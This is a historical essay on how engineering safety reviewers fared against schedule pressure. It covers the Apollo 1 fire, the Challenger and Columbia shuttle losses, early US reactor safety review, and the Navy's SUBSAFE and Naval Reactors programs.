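In August 1966 NASA accepted Command Module 012, which was to carry the first Apollo crew, and had it shipped to Florida. NASA had told North American eight months earlier to finish its work before shipping, but it certified the module with unfinished work listed on the certificate. According to the Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, 113 significant engineering orders, or instructions to make or change something, were unfinished at delivery. Another 623 followed, and 22 of those were missing from the spacecraft's records when it burned. The board could not establish how many items were open when the module left the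 factory.

Test teams worked around the clock, taking off only Christmas and New Year's Day. They twice replaced the environmental control unit, which supplied the cabin's oxygen and cooling, because of problems with it. The coolant could corrode wiring and, once dry, left a residue that conducted electricity and could burn. The launch slipped from October 1966 to February 1967.

The astronauts had asked for 45 improvements, and North American had acted on 39 of them. It was saving the rest, including a new hatch, for later spacecraft. The astronauts wanted it mostly because it would make it easier to do spacewalks and to get out after landing.

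### Thomas Baron's reports

Thomas Baron was a quality control inspector for North American in Florida. In December 1966, he told his hospital roommate, a technical writer at the launch center, that he feared a disaster. The roommate told NASA, and a NASA inspector interviewed Baron twice. Baron complained of poor workmanship, dirt, improper tests and unauthorized departures from instructions. He believed his earlier complaints had never got past his supervisor.

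NASA's managers decided that Baron's charges were mainly matters for North American and asked the company to look into them. Company officials interviewed Baron and told NASA the result, but sent no written report to the manager who had asked for the inquiry. On January 5 North American announced that it was dismissing Baron. He then wrote a 57-page account of his charges, which reached the same NASA manager on January 26, the day before the fire.

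The next day John Hansel, the company's quality control chief, told a reporter that Baron was one of the most conscientious inspectors he had ever had. By the reporter's account, Hansel also agreed that most of the alleged faults were real. But he said Baron was too much of a perfectionist and "couldn't bend and allow deviations from test procedures". R. E. Reyes, a NASA engineer, said that if the center had heeded all of Baron's reports, nobody would have reached the Moon until 2069.

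Reyes judged Baron's reports by how long they would delay the landing. He had some reason to be exasperated, since Baron admitted filing so many that his department ran out of forms. An inspector who reports everything leaves his managers to work out which faults are dangerous, but someone still has to do that, and counting the reports is no substitute.

NASA's historians, in the chapter on American Spacecraft, conclude that both NASA and the company took Baron more seriously than the newspapers suggested, that he had no proof of a major deficiency, and that none of the faults he reported could have caused the disaster. The first conclusion is largely fair, because NASA responded within hours of hearing about him. But the agency left the inquiry to the company he was accusing, which then fired him. The last conclusion is too strong, because the source of ignition is unknown. Baron did not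 predict an oxygen fire, but the Review Board later found deficient wiring, poor quality control and uncertified equipment in the cabin, roughly the conditions he had described.

### January 27, 1967

The test that day was a rehearsal of the countdown, with the spacecraft on its own power. At 5:30 the evening before, the test organizers had issued a 209-page revision of the procedure, and four more pages followed in the morning. The Apollo 204 Review Board found that the revision did not contribute to the accident but came too late for people to learn it properly. The rules also required NASA and the contractor to complete and sign a list of conditions to be met before the test could begin. Neither had signed it, but they had agreed orally to go ahead.

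NASA labeled tests "hazardous" only if they involved things like fuel, live explosives or altitude chambers. This rocket was unfueled, so the test did not qualify, and no fire, rescue or medical team stood by.

Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee climbed into the spacecraft at 1 p.m. Grissom noticed a smell like sour buttermilk in his oxygen, and the team took a sample and carried on. An alarm for high oxygen flow kept going off, and engineers attributed the flow to the crew's movements. Communications were sometimes so bad that the test conductor could not understand the crew, and at 5:40 he stopped the countdown to fix the problem.

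At 6:31 one of the astronauts reported a fire. The board thought an electrical arc near the floor was the most likely cause. Flames spread quickly through the combustible material in the cabin, and the rising pressure split the module open about 15 seconds after the report. The fire used up the oxygen within about 25 seconds.

The hatch opened inward, so the pressure inside held it shut. Even without that pressure, opening it took at least 90 seconds. The astronauts lost consciousness from toxic gases and died soon afterwards. Six men outside worked through smoke and heat for nearly five minutes to get the hatch off. The first firefighters arrived after almost nine minutes and the first doctors after almost twelve.

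NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch but rejected it because it might open by accident in space. According to the Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences, NASA also did without the hatch and a fire extinguisher partly because it believed it had removed every source of ignition. The crew's protection against fire therefore depended heavily on that mistaken belief.

### Schedule pressure or overconfidence?

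Critics quickly blamed the deadline. Senator William Fulbright said the root of the tragedy was the "inflexible, but meaningless, goal" of reaching the Moon by 1970, and the New York Times made much the same charge. A year later, the Senate committee concluded instead that NASA's long run of successful tests in pure oxygen had "led to overconfidence and complacency".

The history of the practice supports the committee's view. Kurt Debus, the director of the launch center, testified that the habit of underestimating such a fire went back to Alan Shepard's flight on May 5, 1961, almost three weeks before Kennedy set the goal. The Air Force, which had no Moon landing deadline, lost two airmen to a fire in a pure-oxygen chamber within days of the Apollo fire. The astronauts had the right to refuse to board an unsafe spacecraft, but Frank Borman, an astronaut on the Review Board, said that none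 of them had seriously considered a fire. NASA had also shown that it was willing to wait by delaying the launch about four months to repair known faults.

The safe record was weaker evidence than it seemed, as Louis Slotin's dozen successes at Los Alamos had been. Most of it came from the Mercury and Gemini capsules, which were smaller and simpler than Apollo's.

The best evidence for schedule pressure comes from NASA's administrator, James Webb, who told the committee in November 1967 that the redesigned capsule included improvements that NASA had known about before the fire but "could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". He gave the removal of combustible material as an example, though his wording leaves some doubt about whether NASA knew about that improvement before the fire or learned of it from the fire.

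Both official inquiries had reasons to avoid criticizing the deadline harshly. Six of the Review Board's eight members worked for NASA. The Senate committee wanted Apollo to continue and called the target date "essential to efficient management". Senators Brooke and Percy supported the committee's report but wrote that the goal should be "more incentive than directive", and that missing it for the sake of safety would not be a disaster.

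Overconfidence better explains why nobody classed the test as hazardous. Reclassifying it would have taken almost no time, and the center already had emergency procedures for hazardous tests. But a rescue team alone would probably not have saved the crew, who were unconscious long before anyone could open the hatch. They needed a cabin with less flammable material and a faster way out. A new hatch was already planned for later spacecraft. If Webb's example referred to what was known before the fire, the flammable material stayed in this spacecraft because of the schedule.

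## NASA after the fire, 1967 to 2003

After the fire of January 1967 killed three astronauts, NASA did not fly another crew until October 1968. Its managers used the 20 months to rebuild the spacecraft and tighten control over its design. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, deputy administrator Robert Seamans told them within weeks of the fire to scrap the official dates of all crewed Apollo flights and keep only an internal working schedule, although Kennedy's deadline for the landing still stood.

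### Rebuilding the cabin

The new hatch opened outward, and according to NASA's *Safety*, the crew could open it in under seven seconds, down from at least 90. George Low, who took charge of the Apollo spacecraft that April, recalls in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* that an inward-opening hatch had been easier to build because cabin pressure sealed it, while the new one was heavier and needed complicated latches.

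Engineers ran more than 3,000 tests on over 500 materials, and replaced nylon with Teflon and glass-fiber cloth. Some of the new materials caused other problems. One fireproof coating absorbed moisture and began to conduct electricity, and the glass cloth shed particles that made the astronauts itch.

The air in the cabin was a harder problem. Engineers could make the cabin safe in pure oxygen at the low pressure used in space, but not at the higher pressure on the launch pad. Carrying a nitrogen mixture all the way to the Moon would have meant rebuilding the spacecraft to hold more pressure. Max Faget, Houston's chief engineer, suggested launching with 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen, then letting the mixture leak out and replacing it with pure oxygen. At the launch-pad pressure of 16.2 psi, the oxygen in that mixture accounts for

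0.60 × 16.2 ≈ 9.7 psi

compared with 16.7 psi on the day of the fire and about 3.1 psi in ordinary air. The cabin would still hold three times as much oxygen as the air outside, so NASA tested the mixture in a full-size mockup before adopting it in March 1968.

### Who could say no

Low put every design change before a control board that met at noon on Fridays and often ran until late at night. Between June 1967 and July 1969 the board considered 1,697 changes and approved 1,341, turning down about one in five. Low made all the decisions himself and explained them in front of the people who most disliked them. The board had real power, but it was not an independent technical authority because Low, its chairman, was also responsible for the schedule.

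Other reviewers had less power. Late in 1967, senior managers found that 23 meters of cable in the first spacecraft due to carry a crew might burn. They left most of it in place because replacing it could damage the wiring around it. *Chariots for Apollo* describes how a separate board that reviewed materials asked Low to justify this. He gave his reasons, then reminded the board's spokesman that it could only recommend. The managers may well have been right about the cable. Low did require further review of such exceptions, but that review went through his own board and then to the Apollo program director.

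NASA also hired Jerome Lederer, a pioneer of aviation safety, to build a safety program, and set up an Office of Flight Safety, which NASA (1968) described as independent of the flight program office. That independence was incomplete because money for the safety offices was tied to the programs they oversaw, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), written after the loss of a space shuttle.

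Congress also wanted oversight from outside the agency, so it created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel. The panel has up to nine members, up to four of whom may be NASA employees, and it reports to both NASA and Congress. Its legal duties, reproduced in NASA's *Background*, are to review safety studies and operations plans "that are referred to it" and to advise NASA's administrator on hazards and safety standards. The panel's strength was that it could tell Congress what it thought, but the law gave it no power to stop a flight, and the referral wording let NASA influence what it saw.

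### Sending Apollo 8 to the Moon

NASA had planned to test the lunar module in Earth orbit on Apollo 8, but the module was late. On August 9, 1968, Low proposed sending the crew to orbit the Moon without it that December. *The Apollo Spacecraft*, a NASA chronology that draws on his notes, makes clear that he did so because he saw no other way to land before the decade ended. NASA has suggested that Soviet flights that autumn, including an uncrewed trip around the Moon, may have added pressure, but they came too late to have prompted Low's proposal.

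Five days later Thomas Paine, who had succeeded Seamans as deputy administrator, played devil's advocate. The last Saturn V had shaken violently in April, and he reminded the group that they had recently been debating whether to put a crew on the next one. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, he then asked twelve officials for their views, and none objected. Wernher von Braun said that once they had decided to put men on the rocket, it did not matter how far they went. Distance did not change the risk of the launch, but it made the return riskier, because a crew in Earth orbit can be home within hours, while the trip from the Moon takes about three days and cannot begin unless the spacecraft's main engine fires.

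NASA administrator James Webb was shocked by the plan to send Apollo 8 to the Moon. He allowed preparations but would not approve a lunar flight until Apollo 7 had tested the spacecraft in Earth orbit. NASA did not make the plan public until then. According to NASA's *50 Years Ago*, the agency announced on August 19 only that Apollo 8 would fly without the lunar module and that it was considering various objectives. Outside critics therefore had nothing definite to object to until the decision was made.

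Apollo 7 went very well. General Samuel Phillips, the program director, then set out the arguments for and against the proposed Apollo 8 mission in *Apollo 8 Mission Selection* (Phillips, 1968). The disadvantages he listed included the crew's dependence on one engine, the possibility that backup systems would have to last three days, and the chance that a single crewed flight had not exposed every weakness. He also weighed how the mission's success or failure would affect a landing in 1969, and he called the whole assessment "inherently judgmental".

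Paine had asked how reliable the engine was. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, he was told that 4 of 3,200 test firings had failed, none of them with the current design. At that rate, 1 in 800, the single burn to leave lunar orbit would have been riskier than the limit NASA had reportedly once set for an entire mission, a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the crew. The current engine was probably more reliable than that, but nobody seems to have added up the risks of the flight, since NASA had given up such calculations.

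The contractors did not all agree that Apollo 8 should orbit the Moon. Walter Burke of McDonnell Douglas preferred to loop around it without entering orbit, because only one crew had flown the spacecraft. On a suitable path, the Moon's gravity would swing the crew back toward Earth even if the main engine failed. William Bergen of North American granted that orbiting was riskier, but thought repeating Apollo 7 would be "a risk with no gain". Paine, by then acting administrator, approved the orbital flight on November 11, and Apollo 8 flew successfully at Christmas.

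The reforms had made NASA much less tolerant of fire risk in the cabin. There is little sign that they made the agency less willing to take other large risks, but it now examined those risks more carefully. Managers wrote down the case against flying Apollo 8, made the flight depend on the result of Apollo 7, and planned points at which the crew could stay in Earth orbit or turn back. This was a considerable improvement on the unsigned checklist of January 1967. The main weakness was that nearly all of the twelve men Paine questioned in August 1968 were responsible for achieving a landing, and Lederer, the director of manned space flight safety, was not among them.

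### Why NASA still met the deadline

George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight, later told Congress that the fire had added $410 million in direct costs and delayed the first crewed flight by about 18 months. But the Moon landing was delayed less. At the time of the fire, the schedule allowed for a landing before the end of 1968. The landing came in July 1969, about seven months after that date, and part of that delay would probably have happened without the fire.

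NASA could rebuild the Apollo cabin while it waited for other parts of the project to be ready. The lunar module was still unfinished 19 months after the fire, and the Saturn V needed repairs after its flight in April 1968. NASA also had a newer version of the spacecraft well along in manufacturing, with many of the improvements already in the design, and enough money to pay for the rest. Before the fire, managers had treated some of those improvements as too disruptive to the schedule. They probably overestimated how much a safer cabin would delay the landing.

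This was partly luck, because if the lunar module had been ready in 1967, the same repairs could have delayed the landing by more than a year.

### The night before Challenger

NASA's budget fell from almost 4% of federal spending at its Apollo peak to about 1% or less from the early 1970s on. The agency promised a reusable vehicle that would make spaceflight routine to win approval for the space shuttle in 1972, and from 1982 it called the shuttle operational. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that the country's reliance on the shuttle for launches had created "relentless pressure" to fly more often.

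The shuttle's solid-fuel boosters had joints that were each sealed by a pair of rubber O-rings. Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but on several flights it did. In January 1985, after three unusually cold nights on the pad, gas burned past the first ring of one joint and reached the second. Engineers knew they needed to test how the rings behaved in the cold, but the tests had low priority because the engineers did not expect such weather again.

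On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, told NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the joints on a cold flight a year earlier. The forecast was far colder. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. The company's managers then asked for a private discussion. One of them told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund changed his mind, and Thiokol recommended a launch. The next morning Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. The senior officials who gave final approval had not heard about the objection.

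The engineers' argument had a real weakness, because O-rings had also suffered damage on a flight at 75°F. But the people on the call compared only the flights with damage. The commission later counted all of them. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with damage would have been

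(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 0.003

or about 1 in 300. Anyone with the flight records could have made this comparison in an evening.

Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, also asked people at NASA how likely a shuttle was to be lost. Working engineers put the chance at about 1 in 100 per flight, and managers at about 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost three centuries and expected to lose only one. The record of 24 flights without a loss was weak evidence for that figure, because there was a 79% chance of such a record even if the engineers were right.

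### Did the managers break the rules?

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that engineers and managers had mostly followed NASA's rules. This contradicted the familiar account, in which managers knew the danger and ignored the rules to keep to the schedule. Each time gas damaged a ring, engineers and managers analyzed it, judged the damage acceptable and presented their reasons at the required reviews. That judgment became the starting point for the next flight, so slightly worse damage looked like a small step. The book introduced the phrase "normalization of deviance" for this pattern. On Vaughan's reading, even the telephone call fitted NASA's habits, since managers routinely demanded hard data from anyone who wanted to overturn an accepted conclusion.

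Vaughan thought the schedule mattered, but she argued that pressure to produce had become so ordinary that people no longer noticed it. Feynman gave a more direct explanation in a passage quoted in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003). He wrote that engineers often could not keep up with the original safety criteria, and that the criteria shifted "so that flights may still be certified in time".

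Vaughan's account is very persuasive about the years before the accident, when there was plenty of paperwork and little sign of anyone hiding a danger. It is less convincing about the night before the launch. NASA normally expected a contractor to show that a launch was safe, but the commission found that this time it made Thiokol prove the launch was unsafe. Still, if Vaughan is largely right, stricter enforcement of the rules would not have saved Challenger, and NASA needed someone whose job was to reopen old decisions.

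### How safety review lost its force

The commission asked for a safety office with direct authority across the agency and independence from its programs. NASA created the office in July 1986 but did not give it that authority. Congress's auditors reported in 1990 that safety offices at the field centers still got most of their money from the activities they were supposed to check. This meant that program managers could buy less safety work when money was short.

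The shuttle's budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power over the decade before 2003, and its workforce shrank from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, by the MIT researchers Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, describes how the attitude to safety changed too. In 1995, a group led by Christopher Kraft, Apollo's former flight operations chief, wrote that the shuttle was about as safe as technology allowed. The group advised NASA to reduce its safety work and dismissed some of the concerns about doing so as a "safety shield conspiracy".

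The clearest example is a panel that NASA set up in 1981 to review new shuttle hazards. Its members and chairman originally came from the safety organizations. The shuttle program asked to send some advisers, who became members after a few years. By 2000 the program ran the panel and supplied its chairman, and its representatives outnumbered the safety engineers. The panel could now review only "out-of-family" problems, meaning those outside NASA's previous experience. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld point out that this excluded the loss of insulating foam from the shuttle's fuel tank, because it had happened so many times before.

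By 2003 NASA tracked 4,222 items whose failure could destroy a shuttle, and it had granted waivers for 3,222 critical items. More than a third of the waivers had gone at least ten years without review.

The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel missed some of this. In 1996 it concluded that handing most shuttle work to a single contractor had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, a team NASA appointed after several close calls found that the program was using past success to justify taking more risk. In April 2002 Richard Blomberg, who had recently chaired the advisory panel, told Congress that he had never been so worried about the shuttle's safety. His concern was more about later flights than the next one, which made it easy to put off acting on his warning.

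### Columbia and February 19, 2004

By 2001 the International Space Station was late and over budget, and the White House had put NASA on a kind of probation. To recover its credibility, the agency promised to finish the station's American core with a launch on February 19, 2004. The date was reasonable when managers chose it. Then technical problems grounded the shuttles, but the end date stayed fixed, so by late summer 2002 NASA needed to fly ten missions in under 16 months.

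NASA headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the target launch date, February 19, 2004. Employees found it funny because they did not think anyone could meet the date. Sean O'Keefe, the administrator, received monthly briefings in which more than half the slides typically dealt with how many days the schedule had to spare. Managers looked for extra days by cutting tests, adding shifts and planning work over the holidays. In December 2002 they told him that the launch would most probably come between March 19 and April 19, 2004, but that the target was still February 19.

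In October 2002, a large piece of foam came off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit one of the boosters. The tank was designed not to shed foam, but it had done so since the first flight in 1981. Managers had classed every earlier known loss from that spot as an anomaly. This time they recorded a lesser "action", due after the next launch, and then postponed it until after Columbia's. The headquarters safety office presented an estimate that the same area had a 99% chance of not shedding foam. Investigators later found that it had shed foam on about one flight in ten, so the safety office had also underestimated the risk.

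Columbia took off on January 16, 2003, and foam from the same area struck its left wing 82 seconds later. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers decided the pictures were unnecessary. Linda Ham, who led the team managing the flight, wrote that the reasoning used to clear the previous launch "was lousy then and still is". She was mostly concerned with what the strike would mean for the next mission. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing during reentry, and all seven astronauts died.

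Senior managers told investigators that there had been no undue pressure to meet the date, while many employees described a great deal. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board believed the employees, but wrote only that the date "may well have subtly influenced" the handling of the foam. That caution seems right, since NASA had grown used to foam long before it chose the date. An earlier flight suggests how much vigilance had faded by Columbia's last flight. In December 1988, on the second mission after Challenger, debris hit Atlantis. Mission Control underestimated the damage until the shuttle landed, but it did have the crew inspect it with a camera the day after the strike.

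In 2003, NASA was working toward a 2004 deadline that came from a promise about budgets, not a race with a rival. The pressure it caused still looked much like Apollo's. One worker, asked about the date, wondered whether missing it would mean "the end of NASA". The similarity suggests that a national mission is not necessary for this kind of harm. However, the investigators traced NASA's "can-do" attitude to the race with the Soviet Union, when employees felt part of a historic struggle.

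The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main organizational finding was that the shuttle program controlled its own schedule, budget, safety work, technical requirements and waivers. One man at the Houston center held four overlapping safety roles and had to give an independent assessment of his own activities. After comparing NASA with the Navy's submarine and reactor programs, the board recommended an independent technical authority funded directly by headquarters.

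At a House Committee on Science hearing in September 2003, chairman Sherwood Boehlert worried that NASA was already rushing toward unrealistic dates for the next launch (hearing record, *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report*, 2004). Later that month, all 11 members and consultants of the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel resigned. In a letter published in part by SpaceNews, the panel's chair, Shirley McCarty, told NASA Administrator Sean O'Keefe that the resignations would give him and Congress "the freedom to revitalize the Panel". New members could bring fresh judgment, but they would have no power to stop a launch unless the law changed.

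## Reviewers with power to stop urgent work: reactors, submarines and vaccines, 1947 to 2020

The first American experts to review reactor safety had even less power than NASA's advisory panel, because their warnings went only to the agency they advised, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). The AEC took over the Manhattan Project's work in 1947. In 1954 Congress let private companies build reactors and told the AEC both to encourage the new industry and to protect the public from it.

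Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, explain that forecasters saw no immediate need for nuclear power stations. Officials hurried to build them mainly because they feared that the Soviet Union would do so first and win over countries short of energy. Thomas Murray, one of the AEC's five commissioners, warned in 1953 of a "nuclear power race".

### The Committee for Reactor Prevention

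In 1947 the AEC set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee under Edward Teller, the physicist who had once asked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. His friends called it the Committee for Reactor Prevention. Engineers usually learn from failures, but a failed reactor could endanger a whole city, so the committee tried to anticipate accidents on paper. It asked the designers of each reactor to imagine the worst possible accident and show that their safeguards would prevent it, and then its members tried to think of a worse one.

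Mazuzan and Walker (1984), in *Controlling the Atom*, give the committee's early rule for how far to keep people from a reactor:

R = 0.01 × √P

where R is the radius of the closed zone in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. A reactor of 10,000 kilowatts needed one mile. A reactor of 3 million kilowatts, about what a large modern power station uses, would have needed 17. Power companies wanted to build close to their customers, so a rule like this was expensive for them.

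The AEC respected the committee but asked it only technical questions. The commissioners themselves decided how much risk the reactor program justified.

### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from Detroit. The reactor, named after Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder cooled by liquid sodium and meant to produce more fuel than it used. Two months earlier, a small experimental breeder in Idaho had partly melted during a test that went wrong within two seconds.

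The safety committee, by then called the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, sent the AEC its opinion on June 6. It found "insufficient information available at this time" to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. It wanted many more experiments, and some members wanted a prototype built at a remote site first. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist on the committee, wrote that new technology always brings surprises, and that many of them concern "matters of apparently trivial detail".

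On June 28 the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told a House subcommittee that the companies would break ground on August 8 and that he planned to attend, although the AEC had not yet decided whether to let them build. The next day Murray read the safety committee's conclusions to the same subcommittee, mainly to argue for more research money. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the congressional committee that oversaw the AEC, asked for the full letter. The AEC sent it on condition that he keep it confidential, and he sent it back. The AEC refused to give the letter to the governor of Michigan.

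The commissioners voted 3 to 1 for a construction permit on August 1. Harold Vance, who voted for it, acknowledged that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". Few records from these programs link a relaxed requirement so directly to the importance of the work. Murray, who had talked of a race three years earlier, voted against the permit, so believing in the race did not require skipping the safety check.

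The permit was easier to defend than the secrecy because it was conditional, and the companies would need a second license to run the reactor. The safety committee's chairman thought this a good solution for the time being, and Brooks had written that the AEC should weigh the program's national importance. The risk was that a regulator would find it much harder to refuse a license for a finished reactor than for an unbuilt one. Three labor unions made that argument in court and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961.

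The reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of sodium and some of the fuel melted, though nobody was hurt. The piece came from a lining the designers had added late as a safety measure. The committee's main technical worries were unrelated to the lining, but the accident was the kind of surprise Brooks had described.

### Publication instead of a veto

The AEC's staff argued for keeping the letter secret because advisers might write less frankly if they knew the public would read their reports, and good people might refuse to serve. The committee's members were less worried. When their chairman polled them that autumn, they agreed that Anderson should have the reports he wanted, although most did not want release to become routine.

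Anderson wanted a law, and the nuclear industry's need for accident insurance gave him a way to get one. Private insurers would not cover the full cost of a major accident, and General Electric told Congress that it would stop work on a power station near Chicago unless the government covered the rest. A study for the AEC had estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill up to 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cost $7 billion. A few of the experts consulted for the study put the chance of such an accident between one in 100,000 and one in a billion per reactor each year, but the study described these figures as having "no demonstrable basis in fact".

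Anderson attached his proposals to the insurance bill, and the AEC accepted them because it wanted the insurance. The law of September 1957 made the safety committee permanent and required it to review every power reactor. It also made the committee's reports public and required a public hearing in each case. Representative Chet Holifield proposed an amendment barring the AEC from licensing any reactor that the committee opposed, but the House voted it down overwhelmingly.

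The change took effect quickly. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (1957), dated November 5, reviewed a test reactor planned near Sandusky, Ohio, by the agency that soon became NASA. The AEC could still overrule the committee but now had to do so publicly. This was an improvement, because in 1956 Anderson and the governor had learned of the committee's doubts only through a commissioner who broke ranks.

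### Splitting the agency

Anderson and Holifield had also called in 1956 for separating the AEC's two jobs. Congress had combined the jobs because reactor experts were scarce and two agencies would have competed for them. By the 1960s that reason was weaker, and critics were accusing the AEC of lax rules on radiation, reactor safety and the siting of plants. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own researchers doubted that the emergency cooling systems in its licensed reactors would work.

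According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power eventually agreed that different agencies should promote and regulate it. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the law separating the two roles to October 11, 1974. The NRC took over regulation the following January, while research and promotion went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The law came 18 years after the Fermi dispute, and supporters of nuclear power had accepted the separation partly because the AEC's assurances no longer persuaded people.

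The separation has since weakened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the safety committee's work cut to the minimum required by law, which the NRC interprets as reviewing new reactors and proposed safety standards. The president could shrink the committee but not abolish it, because Congress had written its duties into law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, a bill from July 2026, would change that law. E&E News' *How the NRC lost its independence* reports that Energy Department officials now sit on a board steering the rewrite of the NRC's rules, and quotes a White House spokesperson on "America's energy dominance".

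### The loss of USS Thresher

The Navy gave its reviewers more power than publicity alone could provide, but only after a disaster. On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England with 129 people aboard. It was the first of a new class that was faster and quieter than earlier American submarines and could dive deeper.

The Navy's explanation begins with her pipes, according to Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, testimony to Congress after the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints that had to withstand the full pressure of the sea. During her last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, a new method, on a "not-to-delay" basis, meaning that the tests must not hold up the ship. Of those joints, 14% were substandard. If the rest were similar, she went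 to sea with about

0.14 × 3,000 = 420

bad joints. The Navy believes that at least one failed and flooded the engine room. Salt water then short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and ice blocked the pipes that should have blown water out of the ballast tanks.

Nobody knows the exact cause. Bruce Rule, who analyzed underwater recordings for the Navy, has argued that an electrical failure came first and that the submarine flooded only when its hull collapsed. In either account, it lost power and could not surface.

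The rule against delay did its harm after the first test results came in. Testing a small sample was a reasonable way to try a new method, but once one joint in seven had failed, the yard had a strong reason to test the rest. Sullivan does not report anyone citing the Soviet threat as a reason not to test them, and the rule may have been ordinary shipyard practice in a busy fleet.

### How SUBSAFE works

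The Navy restricted how deep its submarines could dive and created the SUBSAFE program within two months. SUBSAFE is deliberately limited to keeping water out of a submarine and getting the submarine back to the surface if water gets in. Other programs deal with fire, weapons and the reactor, and SUBSAFE is not responsible for whether the submarine completes its mission.

The Navy marks the boundary of the program on each submarine's drawings. Every structure, pipe and valve inside the boundary must meet written requirements for design, material, fabrication and testing. For each job, workers produce what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as a weld record, a pressure test result or a signed form tracing a piece of metal to its supplier. The Navy will not certify a part without this evidence, however good the work was. If anyone later opens a certified system, workers must redo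 its paperwork.

Auditors then examine a sample of the work on a submarine before it goes to sea. In separate audits, they examine the habits of a shipyard, a contractor or the headquarters.

Three offices take part in the final decision to certify a submarine. The program manager is responsible for cost and schedule and must show that the submarine is ready. Only the technical authority can approve an exception to the requirements. The safety office runs the audits. All three attend when the manager presents the evidence, and any of them can stop the certification until someone resolves the problem. A manager who is running late therefore cannot relax a requirement, and an engineer who refuses an exception is not responsible for the delay.

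The program has also had failures. Reviews in the mid-1980s found that years of success had been followed by complacency, and that people had begun to treat the standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy's auditors had noticed the trend, and an independent safety office, set up in 1985, pressed for corrections. The documents used as proof were also easier to fake than the Navy assumed. In 2020 the foundry Bradken admitted that it had supplied substandard steel castings for submarines. Its chief metallurgist had falsified strength tests for decades, and the auditors had accepted her paperwork.

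### Sixteen losses and one

The Navy has never lost a submarine certified under SUBSAFE. It lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years, and by 2003 it had lost one more, Scorpion, in 1968. Scorpion was not certified because the Navy had put off some of its safety work, but Sullivan says the evidence points to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented.

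At the old rate, it would have lost about 13 submarines in those 40 years. But that comparison flatters SUBSAFE, because many of the early losses involved primitive boats. Between the end of the Second World War and 1963 the Navy lost only three outside combat: Cochino, Stickleback and Thresher. At that rate, it would have expected 6.7 losses in the next 40 years, and the chance of one or none would have been

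e^(−6.7) × (1 + 6.7) ≈ 0.01

or about 1 in 100. Even this is a little generous, since a reform that follows a disaster always has a bad year just before it. Without Thresher, the chance rises to about 1 in 16. Better designs and training may also explain some of the improvement. The record is good evidence that submarines became safer, and fair evidence that SUBSAFE was one of the reasons.

### Naval Reactors

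The Navy's nuclear engineers took almost the opposite approach. Naval Reactors, founded in 1948, is responsible for a submarine's reactor from its design to its last repair. It has no separate safety office because everyone there is responsible for safety. NASA (2003) describes a flat organization in which every technical manager concerned, as well as the program manager, must agree to an important decision. If nobody disagrees, managers must look for objections.

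Admiral Hyman Rickover founded the Naval Reactors program and ran it for 34 years. His successors serve eight-year terms. Most program managers leave before a hurried decision causes trouble, but a director who stays that long will probably have to deal with the results. Long tenure also helped Rickover resist admirals and contractors who wanted things sooner.

By 2003 the organization had put 27 reactor designs to sea in 210 ships and accumulated more than 5,400 reactor-years of operation. The Navy reports no reactor accidents. An accident-free record of that length rules out accident rates above about one in 1,800 reactor-years, at the 95% confidence level. That is impressive for reactors on warships, but it cannot show that an accident is nearly impossible.

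Naval Reactors complicates the lesson of the AEC because it also both builds reactors and judges their safety. Combining the jobs seems to have worked there because the same people had technical control, long careers and one customer, whose crews slept a few yards from the reactor. The arrangement also depended heavily on choosing the right director, and outsiders would have had great difficulty correcting a bad one because much of the work was secret. Even Rickover's engineers learned from the loss of the submarine Thresher that their procedures made restarting a reactor after a sudden shutdown slow, and they then developed a faster way.

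### What NASA learned, and when

NASA had begun studying both programs in August 2002, before Columbia launched on its fatal flight on January 16, 2003. NASA (2002), an interim report dated December 20, praised the Navy for rarely granting waivers and for having a separate organization check compliance. It suggested that NASA consider the same arrangement.

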